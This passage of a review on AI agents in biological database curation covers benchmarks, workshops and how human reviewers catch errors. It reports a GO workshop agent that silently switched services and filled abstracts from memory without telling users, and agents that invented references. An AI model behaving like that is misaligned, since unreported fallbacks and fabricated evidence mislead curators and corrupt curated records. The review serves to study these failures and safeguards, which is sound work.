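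This formula tests whether the extracted facts are consistent with each other. Affinage's audit checks names and citations but includes no comparable test. No equation can determine whether a microRNA blocks translation or destroys the messenger RNA, so PERLA's success is limited evidence that biological databases could do without review.

The evaluation covered 20 papers with 101 cells. Where both had recorded a value, Claude Sonnet 4 matched the reference more than 90% of the time. The figure was 96% for current density but 79% for the duration of manufacturing steps. Shabih and colleagues consider this as good as human work. The reference answers may favour the software somewhat, because the experts corrected entries that an early version of the pipeline had already filled in. The paper's lead author then labelled half of the 30 papers used for development and testing.

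PERLA's fixed rules can also exclude papers and records. Only 75 of the 311 relevant papers in those 106 days were free to read, so the system never extracted data from the rest. To avoid theoretical work, it rejects any paper whose title or abstract mentions machine learning or certain simulation methods, even if the researchers also built a cell. It also discards efficiencies of 27.5% or more to keep out a different kind of device. If an ordinary perovskite cell reaches that level, someone will have to raise the limit, or the database will omit the best result in the field.

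### Agents under supervision at the Gene Ontology

GO's agents can choose more of their own steps than Affinage or PERLA can, but experts remain in charge of them. GO's editors develop the ontology partly on GitHub, a website where programmers store files and track changes. *Agents for Everyone* (Carbon, Moxon and colleagues, 2026) reports that GO uses a tool there called dragon-ai-agent, which runs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, through a GitHub service that starts programs automatically.

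*The Cell Ontology in the age of single-cell omics* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for the vocabulary of cell types. A contributor proposes a term in a ticket. Once the ticket has the necessary details, an agent edits the ontology and submits the change as a pull request, which an editor reviews before it takes effect. By the time of the paper, editors had accepted 73 pull requests from the agent GitHub Copilot. The developers also want a second agent to check the accuracy of each proposal before an editor sees it.

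Reviewing every change is more practical for ontologies than for annotations because there are far fewer edits, and a single bad term can affect thousands of records. The OBO Foundry (2026), which coordinates biological ontologies, reported on training sessions with Claude Code and listed validation and reproducibility among the remaining challenges.

On 14 April 2026, GO held a four-hour workshop to teach 37 participants how to use agents. Each used a web browser to work with a copy of Claude Code running on a shared cloud server. They asked the agent first to create and edit files, then to search the literature and write a program, and finally to edit a GO-CAM (causal activity model), which links the activities of several gene products into a pathway. GO has more than 1,500 GO-CAMs, according to *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*.

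The practice model showed how fruit flies make serotonin and melatonin. It included four steps and the genes involved but listed every molecular function as unknown. Participants had to find the right functions and the papers that supported them.

They did this under what Carbon and colleagues call shared control. The curator gave the agent instructions in one window, and the agent edited the model through a connection to Noctua, GO's pathway editor. The curator watched the diagram change in another window and could edit it by hand at the same time. They worked on a test server, so no mistake could reach the published data.

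Under shared control, a curator who sees the agent choose a wrong enzyme can correct it before the agent builds the next step on it, instead of waiting to review a finished draft. But each edit takes effect at once, whether or not the curator has looked at it. In the real database, GO would still need a separate approval step to guarantee that someone had checked every change.

Of the 37 participants, 35 used the agent with Noctua and nine created new models. This suggests curators can learn to work this way quickly. Carbon and colleagues didn't measure whether the models were correct or whether the curators worked faster than they would have without the agent.

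### The false abstracts

One workshop exercise asked the agent to add abstracts to a table of annotations that contained PubMed identifiers. The organisers expected the agent to look up each paper with a PubMed tool. Many participants noticed that the abstracts in their tables sounded right but were not the real ones.

The organisers later found the cause in the agents' logs. The PubMed tool had sometimes failed to log in, perhaps because too many people were using it at once. The agent then switched to another service, which returned incomplete text, and filled in the missing parts from its training data. It didn't tell the user about either step. Carbon and colleagues call this weak fallback or silent degradation, meaning that a system keeps running less reliably without reporting the change.

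This kind of error is particularly dangerous for a curated database because the identifiers were real, so a program that checked only whether each paper existed would have accepted the table. A curator who used the abstract to judge an annotation would have been checking it against invented evidence.

The workshop's error statistics also have no category for invented text. The organisers classified 57 of 5,816 tool calls as misuse, a rate of about 1%, and noted that the agent usually corrected itself. Their other categories cover stopping too early and running out of memory or losing track of the task. A team that watched only the tool error rate could conclude that the agent was working well.

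Carbon and colleagues recommend two kinds of guardrail, which they say work best together. Before the agent writes anything, it gets tools for looking up papers and ontology terms so that it doesn't have to rely on memory. After it writes, an ordinary program checks the output before the agent can finish its turn. GO's developers use validators of this kind to check terms and references.

The workshop had only the lookup tools because the organisers wanted to keep it simple and thought the tools would be enough. A program that fetched each abstract again and compared the text would probably have caught the false ones, but it would have to treat a failed lookup as a failed check. Otherwise, a PubMed outage could disable both guardrails at once.

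### What each system can and can't touch

| System | What the software decides | What it can't change | Where the result goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affinage | which findings count as direct evidence, and how to combine them | the search method and the evidence rules | its own public website |
| Starling | the search filters, most of the datasets' fields, and the contents of each record | the collection of papers and the Judge's five tests | separate public datasets |
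| PERLA | the values for each solar cell | the choice of journals, the fields and the automatic checks | NOMAD, automatically |
| Cell Ontology agent | how to turn a ticket into an edit | the ontology itself, until an editor accepts the edit | a pull request |
| GO workshop agent | which tools to use, what to look up and how to edit the model | GO's production data | a test server |

None of these systems writes unreviewed annotations into GO or UniProt. PERLA comes closest to taking over an expert-curated database, since it extends one that had stopped growing, and NOMAD lets users search the old and new records together.

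The workshop also shows the difference between telling an agent not to do something and preventing it. Claude Code normally asks permission before it runs a command. The organisers turned this off because curators without technical training couldn't judge whether a command was safe. Instead, each participant had a separate account on the cloud server, away from their own files, and the access keys for Noctua worked only on the test server.

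Carbon and colleagues found no unauthorised writes to the production database, and say the agent followed its instruction to use the test server. That is weak evidence that it obeyed, because its access keys wouldn't have let it write anywhere else. The keys were also a more dependable safeguard than the instruction. When the agent's working memory fills up, the software replaces older material with a summary, which can lose instructions but doesn't change what the keys allow. During the workshop, this memory filled up at least once for 32 of the 37 participants.

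## Whether AI annotators are as accurate as curators

The case for giving AI agents the whole task depends heavily on whether they are as accurate as the curators they would replace. Curators make mistakes and often choose different terms for the same paper, so a fair test has to measure them as well as the software. If two trained curators agree on only half of their annotations, an AI system that agrees with one of them half the time may be just as good.

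### How often curators disagree and make mistakes

Camon, Barrell and colleagues (2005), in *An evaluation of GO annotation retrieval for BioCreAtIvE and GOA*, reported the first test of agreement among GO curators. Three curators each picked ten papers they had already annotated and passed them to a colleague, who annotated them again without seeing the original result. The two curators chose the same term 39% of the time. In another 19% of cases, one curator's term was a parent or child of the other's. In the remaining 43%, the terms were unrelated (the percentages add up to 101 because of rounding). Dahdul, Manda and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation of phenotypes using ontologies*, swap the 19% and 43% figures, which makes the curators look much more consistent than they were.

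Most of the disagreement probably came from omissions rather than incorrect terms. When the three curators reviewed the results together, they judged 94% of the annotations correct but found that a curator working alone had captured only 72% of the valid terms. If two curators each find a random 72% of the valid terms, about 44% of the terms they record between them will appear in only one list, which is very close to the 43% in the test.

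This test covered only 30 papers, and GO then had about 18,000 terms, less than half of today's number. Today's curators may agree more or less often than these three did.

Other studies checked the records already in databases. The 1.6% error rate in *Curation Accuracy of Model Organism Databases* comes from five errors in EcoCyc, a database on *E. coli*, and five in the Candida Genome Database. With so few errors, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.8% in EcoCyc and from 0.4% to 3.6% in the Candida database. The people checking the facts first reported 21 errors, but curators rechecked these and kept only 10. Some of the rejected errors were facts that the checker had overlooked in the paper. Four were true facts with a wrong or incomplete citation, which would still matter to anyone tracing a record to its source.

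The study also excluded omissions and overly general terms. *Comprehensive curation and analysis of global interaction networks in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* describes a team that did look for omissions. The team rechecked 4,111 of its own yeast interaction records and found errors in about 4%. It also re-examined papers that both it and other databases had curated. Its own records had missed 5% to 20% of the interactions, and the other databases had missed 36% to 50%.

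Curators, then, are usually right about what they record, but they leave out a lot. An AI system needs precision well above 90% to match them, but recall of around 70% would be typical of a single curator.

### Agents that annotate anatomical traits

The most direct comparison between agents and curators is the phenotype study by Balhoff and Lapp. They reused a benchmark of 203 anatomical characters, with 463 possible states, that Dahdul and colleagues had built from published descriptions of vertebrate anatomy. An annotation links each state to an entity and a quality. For example, "sclerotic ossicles: greatly enlarged" becomes the entity "scleral ossicle", a small bone in the eye, and the quality "increased size". Some states are much harder to annotate. For a pelvic gland that is absent in males, the annotator has to build the entity from several terms because the ontology has no single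 term for it.

Three curators annotated every state separately and then agreed on a consensus version. This became the gold standard, the reference answers for scoring. Some of the scientists who had written the original descriptions also compared the versions, and they rated the consensus as closer to what they had meant than the individual curators' annotations.

Balhoff and Lapp tested five agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini. Each agent had the source papers, the curators' annotation guide, the ontologies and a program that flagged invalid terms. The researchers refined the agents' instructions using the first 50 characters and compared the agents with the curators on the other 153.

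They scored everyone against the gold standard with four measures, all of which give partial credit for a near miss:

- **SimJ** compares the ancestors of two annotations in the ontology, meaning all the more general terms above them. It divides the number of ancestors they share by the number that either has. If one annotation has ten ancestors, the other has eight, and seven are the same, there are 11 different ancestors in all and SimJ is 7 ÷ 11, or 0.64.
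- **Normalised information content** looks only at the most specific ancestor that the two annotations share. The score is high if annotators rarely use that ancestor or anything below it, and close to zero if it covers nearly everything, as "anatomical structure" does.
- **Partial precision** falls when the annotator adds something that the gold standard lacks. It weights each match by its SimJ.
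- **Partial recall** uses the same weights, and falls when the annotator leaves something out.

All five agents scored within the curators' range on nearly every measure. Balhoff and Lapp counted an agent as within range if its whole 95% confidence interval fell within one standard deviation of the curators' mean. The three Claude agents scored well above two of the curators on SimJ, partial precision and partial recall. None of the agents matched the third curator, who had the most training and led by a clear margin on SimJ and partial precision. At list prices, the Opus agents cost 26 and 43 cents per character, compared with an estimated $7 to $54 for a curator's time.

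This is good evidence that agents can match typical curators at this task, but a range based on three people is wide and uncertain. An agent within that range can still be clearly less accurate than the best curator, and a database whose curators were all as accurate as she is would then lose some accuracy by switching to agents.

The benchmark also has some biases that favour the curators and others that favour the AI agents. The three curators wrote the gold standard themselves, so it probably reflects their habits. But the answers have been public since 2018, and the models may have seen them in training. The agents also worked with ontologies that already contained 333 terms that the curators had to notice were missing and add.

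The result doesn't extend to every model, either. Balhoff and Lapp also tried two open models that ran on a laptop. Neither finished annotating the set, and the failures included invented ontology identifiers and papers abandoned halfway.

### Agents that search the fly literature

In the phenotype study, people had already found the papers and listed the descriptions to annotate. In *FlyAOC*, the agent has to do both. The benchmark covers 100 fruit fly genes and supplies 16,898 full-text papers. For each gene, the agent has to find its functions, the parts of the body where it is active, and its other names. The answer key comes from FlyBase and includes only annotations whose evidence appears in the text of those papers.

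They compared four set-ups. In "memorization", the model reads no papers and answers from its training, although it can look up ontology terms. The "pipeline" follows fixed steps and can't go back to correct a bad match. The single agent decides what to search for and read, and keeps all the text in one working memory. In the multi-agent set-up, one agent gives each paper to a separate helper and sees only what the helper extracts.

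The table gives results from the revised version of the paper. All four set-ups used GPT-5-mini, and those that read papers could read up to 16 per gene.

| Set-up | GO terms: recall / precision | Body parts: recall / precision | Other names: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 49.6% / 48.5% | 39.7% / 36.5% | 37.4% / 62.0% |
| Pipeline | 48.9% / 26.4% | 41.9% / 28.8% | 40.5% / 20.3% |
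| Single agent | 47.6% / 47.4% | 48.9% / 36.1% | 49.2% / 48.7% |
| Multi-agent | 53.6% / 44.0% | 58.5% / 33.9% | 57.3% / 47.8% |

The multi-agent set-up had the best recall on all three tasks, but on GO terms it beat the model that read nothing by only four percentage points. The developers conclude that agents mainly use the papers to confirm information the model already has. A curated database can't accept an annotation recalled from memory, because the annotation has no source. The false abstracts Carbon and colleagues found show how easily recalled text can be mistaken for evidence.

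The multi-agent set-up retrieved only 41% of the papers that FlyBase's curators had cited for these annotations. In a further run, it read more papers (32 per gene), but its GO recall fell to 45%.

It also missed more GO annotations about biological processes (65%) than about molecular functions (50%), according to the original version of the paper. Papers often state a gene's molecular function outright, for example that it "encodes a kinase", but the reader usually has to infer the biological process from the results of the experiment.

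No curator has taken the FlyAOC test, so the agents' much lower scores can't be compared directly with the curators' 94% precision and 72% recall. The answer key contains the work of many FlyBase curators since 1992, and a single curator who could read only 16 papers per gene would also miss a lot of it. The agents fall well short of FlyBase's accumulated records, but the benchmark can't measure how far they fall short of one curator.

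### The same kind of model with and without the papers

In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) tested models both on papers the team supplied and in open search. The models had to collect measurements of how tightly calcium binds to troponin C, a protein that helps heart muscle contract. A 2006 review had already compiled these measurements from 19 papers, and the team could obtain 18 of them.

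In the first test, the researchers gave seven models one paper at a time, with detailed instructions from an expert. The models had to report the binding strength in two forms, plus five facts about the experiment, such as the temperature and how the protein was prepared. GPT-5.5 got 95.7% of these details right on average over five runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91.4%, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 90.6%.

The models almost always found the numbers but were less reliable at matching them to the right experiment, and they identified the protein preparation correctly in only 81% of cases. The three papers with the lowest scores dated from 1987 and 1997. Some of the difficult papers reported the same value by two methods, and two were scanned images in which software had garbled the exponents.

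Results also varied from run to run. Kimi K2.6 scored 95% in one run and about 80% in the other four. Across all seven models, 19% of the details were right in some runs and wrong in others, so a single run can give a misleading estimate of a model's accuracy.

For the second test, the team asked seven research agents to find the papers themselves. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, found 54% of the 19 papers on average, though individual runs ranged from 37% to 74%. GPT-5.5 found 39%. Qwen3.7-Plus made up 27 of the 60 different papers it cited, and GLM-5.2 made up 20 of 69. The other five agents made up none. When the researchers scored the extracted details against the whole table from the review, Opus 4.8 got 40% right and GPT-5.5 got 37%.

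Romanov and colleagues also compared models with two reviewers with PhD-level training on a different task, checking ten papers on brain organoids (small lab-grown models of brain tissue) against 23 reporting criteria. The reviewers gave the same yes-or-no answer 79% of the time. The models agreed with one reviewer 84% of the time and with the other 78%, about as often as the reviewers agreed with each other.

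When the reviewers agreed with each other and all five of a model's runs gave the same answer, that answer matched the reviewers' answer 93% of the time. When one run differed, the majority answer matched 65% of the time. Disagreement between runs can therefore help identify the answers most likely to be wrong.

### Why the results differ so much

The three studies gave the software very different jobs and scored them in different ways.

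| | Balhoff and Lapp | *FlyAOC* | Romanov and colleagues, calcium data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | supplied | agent searches 16,898 | supplied, then open search |
| What to record | a given list of descriptions | whatever the agent finds about a gene | seven details of each measurement |
| Near misses | partial credit | partial credit, except for names | no partial credit |
| Extra answers | lower partial precision | lower precision | counted separately |
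| People doing the same task | three curators | none | none |

Having to search for papers seems to affect accuracy the most. GPT-5.5 got 96% of the details right when it was given the papers and 37% when it had to find them. An expert wrote the prompt for the supplied papers, and a language model wrote the one for open search. But the prompt explains little of the drop, because GPT-5.5's accuracy on supplied papers fell by only five points when it used a prompt it had written itself. Paywalls probably explain some of the drop, because more than a third of the real papers that the agents cited were behind one.

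Tasks are also easier when the choices are limited. *Automated Standardization of Legacy Biomedical Metadata Using an Ontology-Constrained LLM Agent* (2026) describes an agent that cleans up old dataset descriptions by looking up the permitted terms for each field in a live ontology service. On three types of tissue-imaging record, it reproduced every reference value that had to come from an ontology. The agent didn't have to decide which facts were worth recording, whereas an agent in FlyAOC has to choose from tens of thousands of GO terms and decide how many apply.

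Agents have particular difficulty when the ontology lacks the right term. FlyAOC tested this by hiding some GO terms from its multi-agent set-up and inviting it to describe the missing concepts in words. The answer key used the hidden terms in 124 annotations. The agents wrote only 49 descriptions, six of which exactly matched a hidden term. They usually chose a related term or left the annotation out. The phenotype study avoided this problem by giving the agents the curators' new terms.

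Whether an AI annotator appears accurate can depend on whether accuracy is measured by precision or recall. GPT-5.5 recovered 99.5% of the expected measurements from the supplied papers, but it also returned 2.7 extra entries for each expected one. The extra entries came from the papers but didn't answer the question. If a database counted them as errors, GPT-5.5's precision would be about 27%.

Partial credit makes it harder to compare studies. For the fly gene *bsf*, a single agent matched two of FlyBase's eight GO terms exactly and came close on four others. For one of these four, it chose "sarcomere", the repeating unit of muscle, where the curators had chosen "Z disc", the boundary between two units. Its recall would be 25% if only exact matches counted, and higher with partial credit. So the multi-agent recall of 53.6% doesn't mean that the agents found 53.6% of the terms, and comparing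 it with the 39% exact agreement among GO curators doesn't show that the agents did better.

### Faults in the answer keys

A low score may also result from a flawed answer key. Suppose that one of the GO curators in the 2005 test had written the key alone, with a precision of 94% and a recall of 72%. A perfect annotator would list every valid term, but the 28% missing from the key would count as errors. Its measured precision would therefore be only 72%, and its measured recall would be 94%.

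FlyAOC's key is much less complete than that. It includes only the 945 of FlyBase's 3,621 GO annotations for these genes that have evidence in the text of the available papers. The developers calculated precision against this set, so an agent could lose marks for an annotation that FlyBase's curators had made from a paper behind a paywall. They acknowledge that this makes false positives unreliable, and they put more weight on recall. The true precision could be well above 44%, although partial credit for wrong terms raises the measured figure.

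The developers also used GPT-5 to decide which annotations belonged in the key. They gave it each annotation with the text of a paper that a curator had cited for it, and asked whether the text supported the annotation. They removed the annotations it rejected, which were about 10% of the GO annotations and 32% of the body-part annotations in the original key. Filtering made sense because some of the evidence appears only in figures, which the agents couldn't see. But GPT-5 may also have rejected annotations because it didn't understand the evidence. Those would be among the hardest for GPT-5-mini to find, so dropping them would make the test too easy. Experts looked at some of GPT-5's decisions, but the developers didn't measure its error rate.

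Keys can also be out of date, like the older microRNA annotations in the GOFlowLLM test, or wrong. Romanov and colleagues found several errors in the 2006 review, including a wrong conversion factor and magnesium values attached to the wrong measurements. They noticed these because almost all the models disagreed with the published table, and corrected the key before scoring. The correction was reasonable, but it probably favoured the models a little, since this method can't find errors that the models share with the table.

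The phenotype study has the best answer key of the three, because several experts discussed every answer and outside scientists compared the result with other versions. Its main weakness is that it has been public for eight years.

### What newer models might change

FlyAOC is the study most likely to be out of date. Its main results come from GPT-5-mini, and the newest model in its comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.6. Romanov and colleagues tested the newest models of the three studies, but they didn't test Claude Opus 5 because it immediately used up their allowance. They used Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to process data and edit the manuscript, but none of the studies measures how well these models curate.

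Earlier model upgrades had mixed effects. In the test with supplied papers, DeepSeek V4 scored almost 18 points higher than V3.2, partly because it followed instructions better. In the original version of FlyAOC, GPT-5 raised GO recall by only two points over GPT-5-mini, at about five times the cost. Combining keyword search with search by meaning helped more, raising the single agent's recall of gene names from 49% to 58% with the same model and number of papers. Newer models will probably read difficult papers better, but they can't read papers that the search misses or the publisher blocks.

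### Where agents match curators, task by task

The evidence that AI annotators match curators is strongest for linking a given anatomical description to ontology terms. Agents did this about as well as typical trained curators, though less well than the best one. Models also seem to match people at judging whether a paper meets a list of reporting criteria, but the evidence comes from only ten papers and two reviewers, who often disagreed.

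AI models could plausibly match curators at extracting measurements from papers supplied to them, but this is unproven. Romanov and colleagues write that the models "approach human-level extraction performance", but no person extracted the same data under the same conditions. A careful expert might score above or below 96%, and the errors in the 2006 review suggest that the expert's score wouldn't be 100%.

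The agents are clearly weak at finding papers. Missing half of the key papers might be tolerable, since human searches are also far from complete. But two of the seven agents also invented references, which no curated database could accept. When agents try to curate everything known about a gene, their results fall well short of FlyBase's records, though how they compare with an individual curator's work is unknown.

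The most important gap is in GO annotation from a supplied paper, because several databases are already testing agents for it. GOFlowLLM scored 87%, below the 94% precision of the curators in 2005, but it was tested on a small sample and had only three terms to choose from.

A direct experiment could settle this. The organisers would choose papers published after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have seen the answers. Two curators and several agents would annotate each paper independently. Other experts would then judge all the annotations against the papers, without knowing which came from a person. A correct annotation would count whoever found it, so the result wouldn't depend on an incomplete answer key. The judges would also need to read some papers in full to look for findings that everyone had missed. In a second round, the curators and agents would get only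 the name of a gene and would have to find the papers themselves.

The experiment would be feasible. Distinguishing a precision of 94% from one of 90% takes roughly 700 annotations each from the AI and the curators, or somewhat more because errors tend to cluster within papers. The curators in the 2005 study made about 13 annotations per paper, so 100 papers should be enough. At their pace, three curators could annotate each paper twice in about a month, and judging the annotations would take additional time.

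## Whether expert review catches the errors

An AI annotator that makes more mistakes than a curator can still produce good records if the person who approves its drafts catches the mistakes. There is much less evidence on whether reviewers catch mistakes than on how accurate the models are.

The main danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of using one's own judgement. A curator might approve a wrong term because the software proposed it, or might not look for a second target gene because the software listed only one. Anchoring is a milder effect, in which the curator thinks about the draft but reaches a conclusion closer to it than if she had started from the paper.

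### How people respond to suggestions

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports that crowdworkers anchored on a language model's suggestions in an annotation task. The task was deliberately ambiguous, so a worker who followed a suggestion wasn't necessarily wrong. The researchers say that crowdworkers may be unusually easy to influence, and they leave open whether experts would reject bad suggestions more confidently.

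Expert indexers at the US National Library of Medicine assign subject headings to the papers in MEDLINE, and in 2002 a program called the Medical Text Indexer began suggesting headings to them. *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025* (Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues, 2026) reviews the program's history. Indexers used 70 to 80% of its top ten suggestions. That rate alone isn't evidence of bias, since indexers should use good suggestions. But a 2007 evaluation found that less-experienced indexers appeared to rely heavily on the program, while some experienced ones ignored it or used it only to check that they hadn't missed a major topic.

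Between 2007 and 2010 the program offered long lists of suggested headings with a precision of about 30%. According to *The road from manual to automatic semantic indexing of biomedical literature*, these poor suggestions made indexers second-guess themselves and take longer over each article. They couldn't tell whether an odd heading was a bad suggestion or something they had overlooked, so they went back to the article to check.

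Automation bias is a bigger concern once most of a tool's drafts are good. Databases want their reviewers to go back to the paper, but reviewers have far more reason to do so when the tool is wrong 70% of the time than when it is right 87% of the time. Reviewers rejected 94% of AutoMAxO's candidate annotations, so they were in little danger of approving everything by habit.

The library has also assessed AI help with gene linking, in which curators connect a paper to the database records of the genes it studies. The software, GNorm2, finds gene names in the text and matches them to identifiers. Wood and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.894 for recognising the names. Islamaj and colleagues published the assessment in 2025, and Giustini and colleagues describe its survey of the library's curators. The curators said ambiguous gene names were a persistent problem, and their feedback led the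 developers to cover more viral and bacterial species. The F1 score measures the software on its own, and neither it nor the survey shows how often a curator using GNorm2 approves the wrong gene or how much time she saves.

Some older experiments measured curation time. In *tagtog* (2014), an expert on maize genes took 6 hours 34 minutes to annotate 20 documents by hand, and 4 hours 5 minutes to correct software annotations of 20 others. She had already practised on the first set, which probably explains some of the time saved. The times alone also don't show whether she checked the suggestions carefully or just accepted them.

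*Mining clinical attributes of genomic variants through assisted literature curation in Egas* (2016) describes a better design. Software had already annotated half of the documents given to seven curators, so each curator's work with suggestions could be compared with their work without them. If other experts then checked both halves for errors, the comparison would measure automation bias directly. A database could run this experiment today with drafts from a language model.

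### Who notices a flawed definition

In *Dynamic Retrieval Augmented Generation of Ontologies using Artificial Intelligence (DRAGON-AI)*, Toro, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues (2024) tested whether experts can spot flaws in AI-written text. Their system drafts new ontology terms. An editor supplies a term's name, the software retrieves similar existing terms, and a language model completes the entry in their style.

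In one evaluation, three models wrote definitions for terms in nine ontologies. Most of the terms were too recent for the models to have seen the official definitions in training. Ontology editors and curators scored the AI definitions and the human ones from 1 to 5 without knowing which was which. The human definitions averaged 4.07 for overall quality, compared with 3.63 for GPT-3.5 and 3.57 for GPT-4.

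Evaluators could also rate their confidence in each score. When their confidence was lowest, they rated AI and human definitions about equally. The gap between the two ratings widened as confidence rose, with a correlation of 0.973. Toro and colleagues call this the "gaslighting effect" because several evaluators said they felt the AI was gaslighting them.

Toro et al. and Wood et al. both conclude that more experienced curators are better at finding flaws. This is plausible, but the study measured confidence, which isn't the same as experience. Causation could also run the other way, since an evaluator who has just found an obvious mistake has good reason to feel confident in a low score. The correlation also appears to be based on only five data points, one for each confidence level.

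The evaluators' task was also easier in one respect than approving drafts, because they had been asked to judge quality and so were looking for flaws. A curator with a long queue of mostly correct drafts may not be looking for them. The models date from 2023, and newer ones probably make fewer obvious mistakes, so the errors left for reviewers would be subtler.

Given this result, one easy precaution could be to have reviewers record their confidence whenever they approve a draft, so that the database can send low-confidence approvals to someone who knows that area better.

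### What a reviewer can and can't see

A reviewer's chance of catching an error depends heavily on whether the draft contains any sign of it.

| Error | What the reviewer needs in order to notice it |
|---|---|
| The term contradicts the quoted passage | the draft alone |
| The term is close to the right one, or too general | knowledge of the ontology |
| The passage is accurate, but another part of the paper undermines it | the full paper |
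| The draft leaves out a gene or a finding | the full paper |
| The decisive result is only in a supplementary file | the supplement |
| The paper's claim is out of date | knowledge of later work |

Verbatim quotations help most with the error in the first row. In the study by Rogic and colleagues, for example, GPT-4o misnamed a mouse strain but quoted the correct name.

The evaluation of GOFlowLLM suggests that this protection is limited. Green and colleagues had curators with access to the full text judge the evidence and the term separately. Of the 60 new papers, the curators judged the evidence adequate in 56 but the term correct in only 52, so at least four of the eight papers with a wrong term had adequate evidence. A reviewer who saw only the passages might have approved some of those drafts.

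Even professionals have difficulty spotting wrong terms that look reasonable. *Goals and strategies for the indexing of publication types and study designs* cites an analysis suggesting that MEDLINE's human indexers missed only about 3% of randomised controlled trials and wrongly applied the label to about 5% of articles. Error rates were much higher for specialised headings. Of the articles labelled as adaptive clinical trials (trials whose design can change as results come in), 46.7% were mislabelled. For papilledema, a swelling of the optic nerve, the heading was wrong in 41% of the case reports examined. Automated indexing may account for some of these errors, but they are a reason not to assume that someone who is reliable on common terms is equally reliable on rare ones. GO has tens of thousands of terms, and most curators regularly use only a fraction of them.

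The review screen can also make acceptance the easiest choice. In AutoMAxO, a reviewer can accept a vague match such as "phenotypic abnormality" with one click but has to search for a better term, which may be why reviewers accepted such matches so often. When the software can't match a candidate's terms to the ontologies at all, the reviewer needs domain knowledge to tell whether the candidate is wrong, according to *Leveraging generative AI to assist biocuration of medical actions for rare disease*.

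### How many errors get through

GOFlowLLM's figures can illustrate how much the reviewers' vigilance matters. If 13.3% of its 1,785 papers have a wrong term, about 238 drafts are wrong and 1,547 are right. The catch rates below are hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that reviewers discard the errors they catch and never reject a correct draft.

| Share of wrong drafts caught | Wrong papers accepted | Error rate among accepted papers |
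|---|---|---|
| 90% | 24 | 1.5% |
| 60% | 95 | 5.8% |
| 30% | 167 | 9.7% |
| 0% | 238 | 13.3% |

In general, if a share *e* of the drafts are wrong and reviewers catch a share *c* of those, the error rate among accepted papers is

*e*(1 − *c*) ÷ (1 − *ec*)

If reviewers catch 60% of wrong drafts, the remaining error rate of 5.8% is about the same as that of the GO curators in the 2005 test, 94% of whose annotations were correct. A 90% catch rate would lower it to about the 1.6% found in the check of two model organism databases. That check used a narrower definition of error, so the true error rate of hand curation probably lies between the two. On these figures, reviewers have to catch between 60% and 90% of wrong drafts to match it.

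At 5 to 10 minutes a paper, the review would take 149 to 298 hours, compared with 893 hours by hand. But a curator who opens every paper and looks for omissions will take longer, so a database's staff can't assume they will get both the highest catch rate and the shortest review time.

The 13.3% may be too low, because it also comes from human review. Any error that the curators missed in the sample of 60 counts as a correct annotation. If the eight errors they found were 80% of the total, about ten papers were wrong, or 17%.

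A more accurate tool doesn't automatically produce a more accurate database. Suppose a tool gets 15% of papers wrong and reviewers catch 90% of the mistakes, which leaves errors in 1.5% of accepted papers. If a later version gets only 3% wrong, but reviewers catch only 40% of the mistakes because they now rarely see one, the error rate rises to 1.8%. Reviewers' attention would have to fall a long way to cancel out such a large improvement, but curators who tracked only the model's accuracy wouldn't notice if it did.

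Curators can catch more errors by fully reading the papers where errors are likely. About 300 of GOFlowLLM's papers have the term for inhibition of translation, which was wrong in half of the sampled cases. Suppose curators read those papers in full and catch 95% of the errors in them, but skim the rest and catch 60%. About 43 papers with errors would get through instead of 95, for an error rate of 2.7%. The extra reading would take 100 to 125 hours. The estimate that half are wrong comes from only ten papers, so curators would need to check it as they went.

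### Measuring the catch rate

Database staff can measure the share of errors that reviewers catch, instead of assuming it, by planting errors. They take drafts known to be correct, introduce a mistake into each, and mix them with the real drafts. The reviewers know that some drafts contain planted errors but not which ones. Airport security tests its screeners the same way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags. Wood and colleagues suggest testing AI systems with deliberately altered data, and planting errors does the same for the people who check those systems.

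Fifty planted drafts would add only 4 to 8 hours to the review of GOFlowLLM's 1,785 papers. If reviewers caught 45 of the 50, the true catch rate would probably be between 78% and 97%. The catch rate can also be used to estimate how many errors have been published. If reviewers catch 80% of the planted errors and reject 200 real drafts as wrong, about 250 real drafts were wrong and about 50 of those were published.

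This works only if the planted errors resemble the real ones. An unrelated GO term would be too easy to spot. Mistakes the tool has made before would work better, such as a misread qRT-PCR result together with the model's persuasive reasoning. Omissions can also be planted by deleting one target gene from a correct draft. A reviewer who never opens the paper will miss nearly all of these omissions, so they would show whether reviewers are reading the papers. Every planted draft needs a hidden marker so that the software can remove it before publication.

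Blind double curation finds real errors, including omissions. A second curator annotates a sample of papers without seeing the AI's draft or the first curator's decision. At half an hour each, 60 papers would take 30 hours. GO curators working independently chose the same term only 39% of the time, so a difference between the two versions doesn't prove that the approved draft was wrong. Another expert has to compare both versions with the paper, preferably without knowing which one began as the AI's draft.

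An ordinary second review takes less work but is less effective. At Gemma, a second curator often reviews an annotation, and the team does occasional audits. Even so, when Rogic and colleagues checked cases where GPT-4o disagreed with the curators, they found errors in the existing records of 230 mouse experiments (about 4% of the mouse total) and 17 cell-line experiments. Most of the errors involved closely related strains, and at least 37% of the cases had inconsistent names in the source. A second reviewer who starts from the first one's answer can easily miss the same inconsistency.

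### Models checking models

The Gemma result is also the best argument for using a model as a checker. GPT-4o could find the curators' mistakes without being more accurate than they were, because it made different mistakes and so its disagreements with them pointed to records worth checking. When the curator annotates first and the model checks afterward, a draft can't anchor the curator, but the database saves no time on the original annotation.

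Wood and colleagues propose having several independent models or pipelines cross-check the annotator's drafts before a human curator sees them. They call this AI-on-AI validation and present it as a promising safeguard, but give no measurements. Its value depends on how often the models make the same mistake.

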